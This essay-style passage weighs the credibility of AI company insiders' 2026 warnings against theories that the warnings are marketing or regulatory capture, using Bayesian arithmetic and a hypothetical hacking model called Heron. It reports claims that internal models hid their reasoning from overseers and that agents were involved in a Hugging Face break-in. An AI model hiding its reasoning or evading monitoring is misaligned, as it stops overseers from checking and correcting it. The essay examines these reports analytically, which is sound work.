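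But working at the company doesn't guarantee access to the model. De Kraker's ranking of Grok 3 looks like a guess, and Lemoine tested LaMDA without having helped to build it. Access also adds less credibility to claims about the future, and most of the 2026 warnings were about the future. Soon after backing Coxon, Hubinger clarified that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he feared superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, according to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026). He probably knows better than any outsider how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but he has no inside knowledge of where that will lead.

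Some insiders also risked or gave up money to speak out. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites Kokotajlo, who risked his equity, and Coxon, who gave his up. Such a sacrifice is good evidence that a person is sincere, but it does nothing to rule out an honest mistake. Lemoine, for example, lost his job over a claim that almost no expert accepted.

The size of these companies is a reason to doubt such claims. Anthropic and OpenAI have roughly 16,000 staff between them, so if one in a thousand badly misjudged something they had seen, 16 people would have an alarming but false story to tell. The stories that reach the public are also not a random sample. Kahn thought the LaMDA story drew so much attention partly because Google had already forced out two well-known critics, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, but their departures had no bearing on whether Lemoine was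 right.

Several insiders who agree may also be fewer independent sources than they appear. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), originally a New York Times article, describes messages Anthropic employees sent one another after Coxon resigned. One wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public". The message is excellent evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, but weak evidence that the beliefs are true, because people who have talked each other into a view will all confirm it. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google were also comparing notes, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, so agreement between companies may not be independent either.

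The same difficulty affects what looks like the best corroboration of the November report, Korbak's warning under his own name some seven weeks earlier that OpenAI was losing sight of what its agents think. Mills's anonymous sources said in the report that internal models were hiding their reasoning. But Mills also spoke to people outside the companies, and Korbak or his two colleagues could have been among them. If so, the two accounts are not fully independent.

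A company's culture can shape what its staff see in a model. Four months before Lemoine went public, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI tweeted that large language models "may be slightly conscious". Emily Bender implied that companies that talked about approaching AGI shared the blame for beliefs like Lemoine's, though Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, did not think his company's statements had contributed. Culture can also keep staff quiet. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, told The New York Times that researchers had long feared looking too alarmist. If so, their earlier silence was weak evidence that they were unconcerned, and the burst of warnings in September 2026 may reflect a greater willingness to speak as much as new findings.

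Gary Marcus comes from outside this culture and is unlikely to want to advertise language models. He had dismissed Lemoine's claim as nonsense, but he took Mills's report very seriously in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026). However, he was relying on her article, and he had argued since 2022 that these models are reckless and hard to control, so his agreement adds no new evidence from inside a laboratory.

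### Are the warnings marketing?

Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, points out that people have often dismissed predictions of disaster as a way to advertise AI or to win regulation that suits the largest companies. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that those spreading fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He said he didn't know the reasons, but suspected that the companies wanted relief from existing laws. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, adds that Nvidia supplies much of the industry's hardware. A slowdown would presumably cost it sales, so Huang has a financial interest too.

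Sacks argued more carefully that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so they can slow down without asking anyone if their unreleased models frighten them. If they insist on new rules first, he would see it as a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own benefit. In November he added that audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones can't. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, notes that Amodei, in his September essay, asks for audits but leaves out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more the more harm its models did.

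Alexander thinks all such theories are clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also found that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei worried on a podcast about how to make rival developers cooperate.

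This refutes the idea that Amodei invented the fear to sell Claude. It doesn't refute Sacks, because a person can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit his own company. It also has little to do with unreleased models, because a professor who fears extinction knows nothing about the models Anthropic has just finished training.

What people or companies give up because of a risk is a better test of their warnings than their biographies are. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026) argued in June that the companies gave up nothing by issuing warnings. Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown and then released its most capable public model within about a week, while both companies were filing to sell shares. The objection was fair in June, but it is weaker now that Anthropic has delayed a training run and OpenAI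 has scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* mentions.

Sacks has also replied to this, writing that caution is simply good business after the Hugging Face attack, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack would bring lawsuits. He may be right about the motive, but a company that holds back a product because it can't rely on the product's behaviour has still supported its employees' warning.

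The marketing theory explains executives' claims much better than those of staff. It can't explain the Llama 4 and Pangu accusations, which made the products look worse. It also doesn't easily explain Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, or Paul Christiano's statement, in the week he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, that the industry "including OpenAI" was not on track to make the risk acceptable. The theory also fits poorly with the firing of staff who spoke out, since companies don't usually fire people for good advertising.

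Townhall's column finds signs of coordination around Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before he posted, and the first three accounts to spread his words belonged to groups with money from a fund that directs an Anthropic investor's giving. This shows that he planned his publicity and had help from sympathetic campaigners, but not that Anthropic wanted the attention weeks before it sold shares to the public. The same column says Anthropic's filing would list a backlash against AI as a risk to investors.

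The political results were also poor. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, and VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. These results don't rule out a scheme, since it could have failed.

The suspicion is most reasonable when the claim is simply that a company has a far better system in the laboratory, because investors like to hear that and many employees own shares. Mills's sources made this claim, but they also said the models might never be safe to sell, which would appeal less to investors.

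### One voice among thousands

A motive matters to the truth of a claim only if it makes people likelier to say it when it is false. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose Heron's maker has 5,000 employees, and the claim is that Heron can break into a hospital's network unaided. All the numbers here are invented. Before anyone speaks out, a reader gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9.

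One employee then posts the claim online without details. Suppose that if it is false, each employee still has a 1 in 5,000 chance of posting it during the year, perhaps after misunderstanding a demonstration. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (4,999 ÷ 5,000)^5,000 ≈ 63%

In a large company, someone is quite likely to make a claim about an unreleased system even if it is false. Suppose the chance of that is about 63%, and the chance that someone would make the claim if it were true is 95%. The second chance is only about 1.5 times the first, so a reader who thought the claim 10% likely to be true should raise that to about 14% after hearing it.

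Suppose instead that the three people who ran the hospital trial each resign and describe the same result. Few people would do this even if they were right, so the chance that each does it might be 10% if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. Each statement would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by 10, and all three would multiply them by 1,000 if they are independent.

| What the reader hears | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
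|---|---|---|
| One vague post from a staff of 5,000 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Three testers, two of whom only repeat the third | 10 | 53% |
| Three independent testers who would profit from the claim | 8 | 47% |
| Three independent testers who pay to speak | 1,000 | 99% |

The third row assumes that the prospect of profit raises each tester's chance of making a false claim from 1% to 5%, so each statement only doubles the odds. By this arithmetic, two dozen anonymous sources could be much stronger evidence than one, or only slightly stronger, depending on how many reached their view independently. Mills's readers can't tell how many did.

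How far to believe a claim depends as much on how likely it already was as on the evidence for it. In 2023 a reader could have been 90% sure that Google had something better than Bard, since companies nearly always have unreleased systems better than their public ones, and even a vague post would have raised that to 93%. Lemoine's claim about Google's unreleased technology therefore needed much less support than his claim that LaMDA was sentient. It also counts against a claim when others who used the system stay silent, as did the hundreds of other people who had talked to LaMDA, but their silence is weaker evidence when contracts stop them from speaking.

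### What would make a claim checkable

An outsider can't test the claim that "Heron is frighteningly good at hacking." Suppose the engineer said instead that on 14 October, in a named trial, Heron broke into a copy of a hospital's network in seven of ten attempts, and that the best public model failed in all ten. Other people could then start checking her claim, and she would have revealed nothing about how to build Heron.

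Naming the test lets outsiders run it, or a similar one, on public models immediately and on Heron if the company releases it. It also means the company must either deny a specific result or leave it unchallenged. The date identifies which version of Heron she means and lets anyone compare the result with what the company was telling the public that week. A dated score for o1 from June 2024 would show how accurate Mira Murati's "not that far ahead" was.

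A document written at the time lets readers correct a claim that changes as other people repeat it. KSL's article put Hubinger's estimate of the risk at under 10%, when he had written that it was above 10%. Any reader could correct that because his post is public, but readers can't check reports of the Q* letter in the same way because it isn't. A private document can still be useful, since the engineer could give it to a regulator in confidence and tell the public only its title and date.

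In judging claims about behaviour, such as a model hiding its reasoning, it helps most to know who else could examine the model. To check such a claim, an outside evaluator needs the same version of the model, the same tools and the original logs. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR's staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, work in its offices for six days. Korbak said METR's investigation revealed the scale of the incident, although METR could report only on what OpenAI let it see. When OpenAI fired him, he wrote that he feared it would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI said the next day that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.
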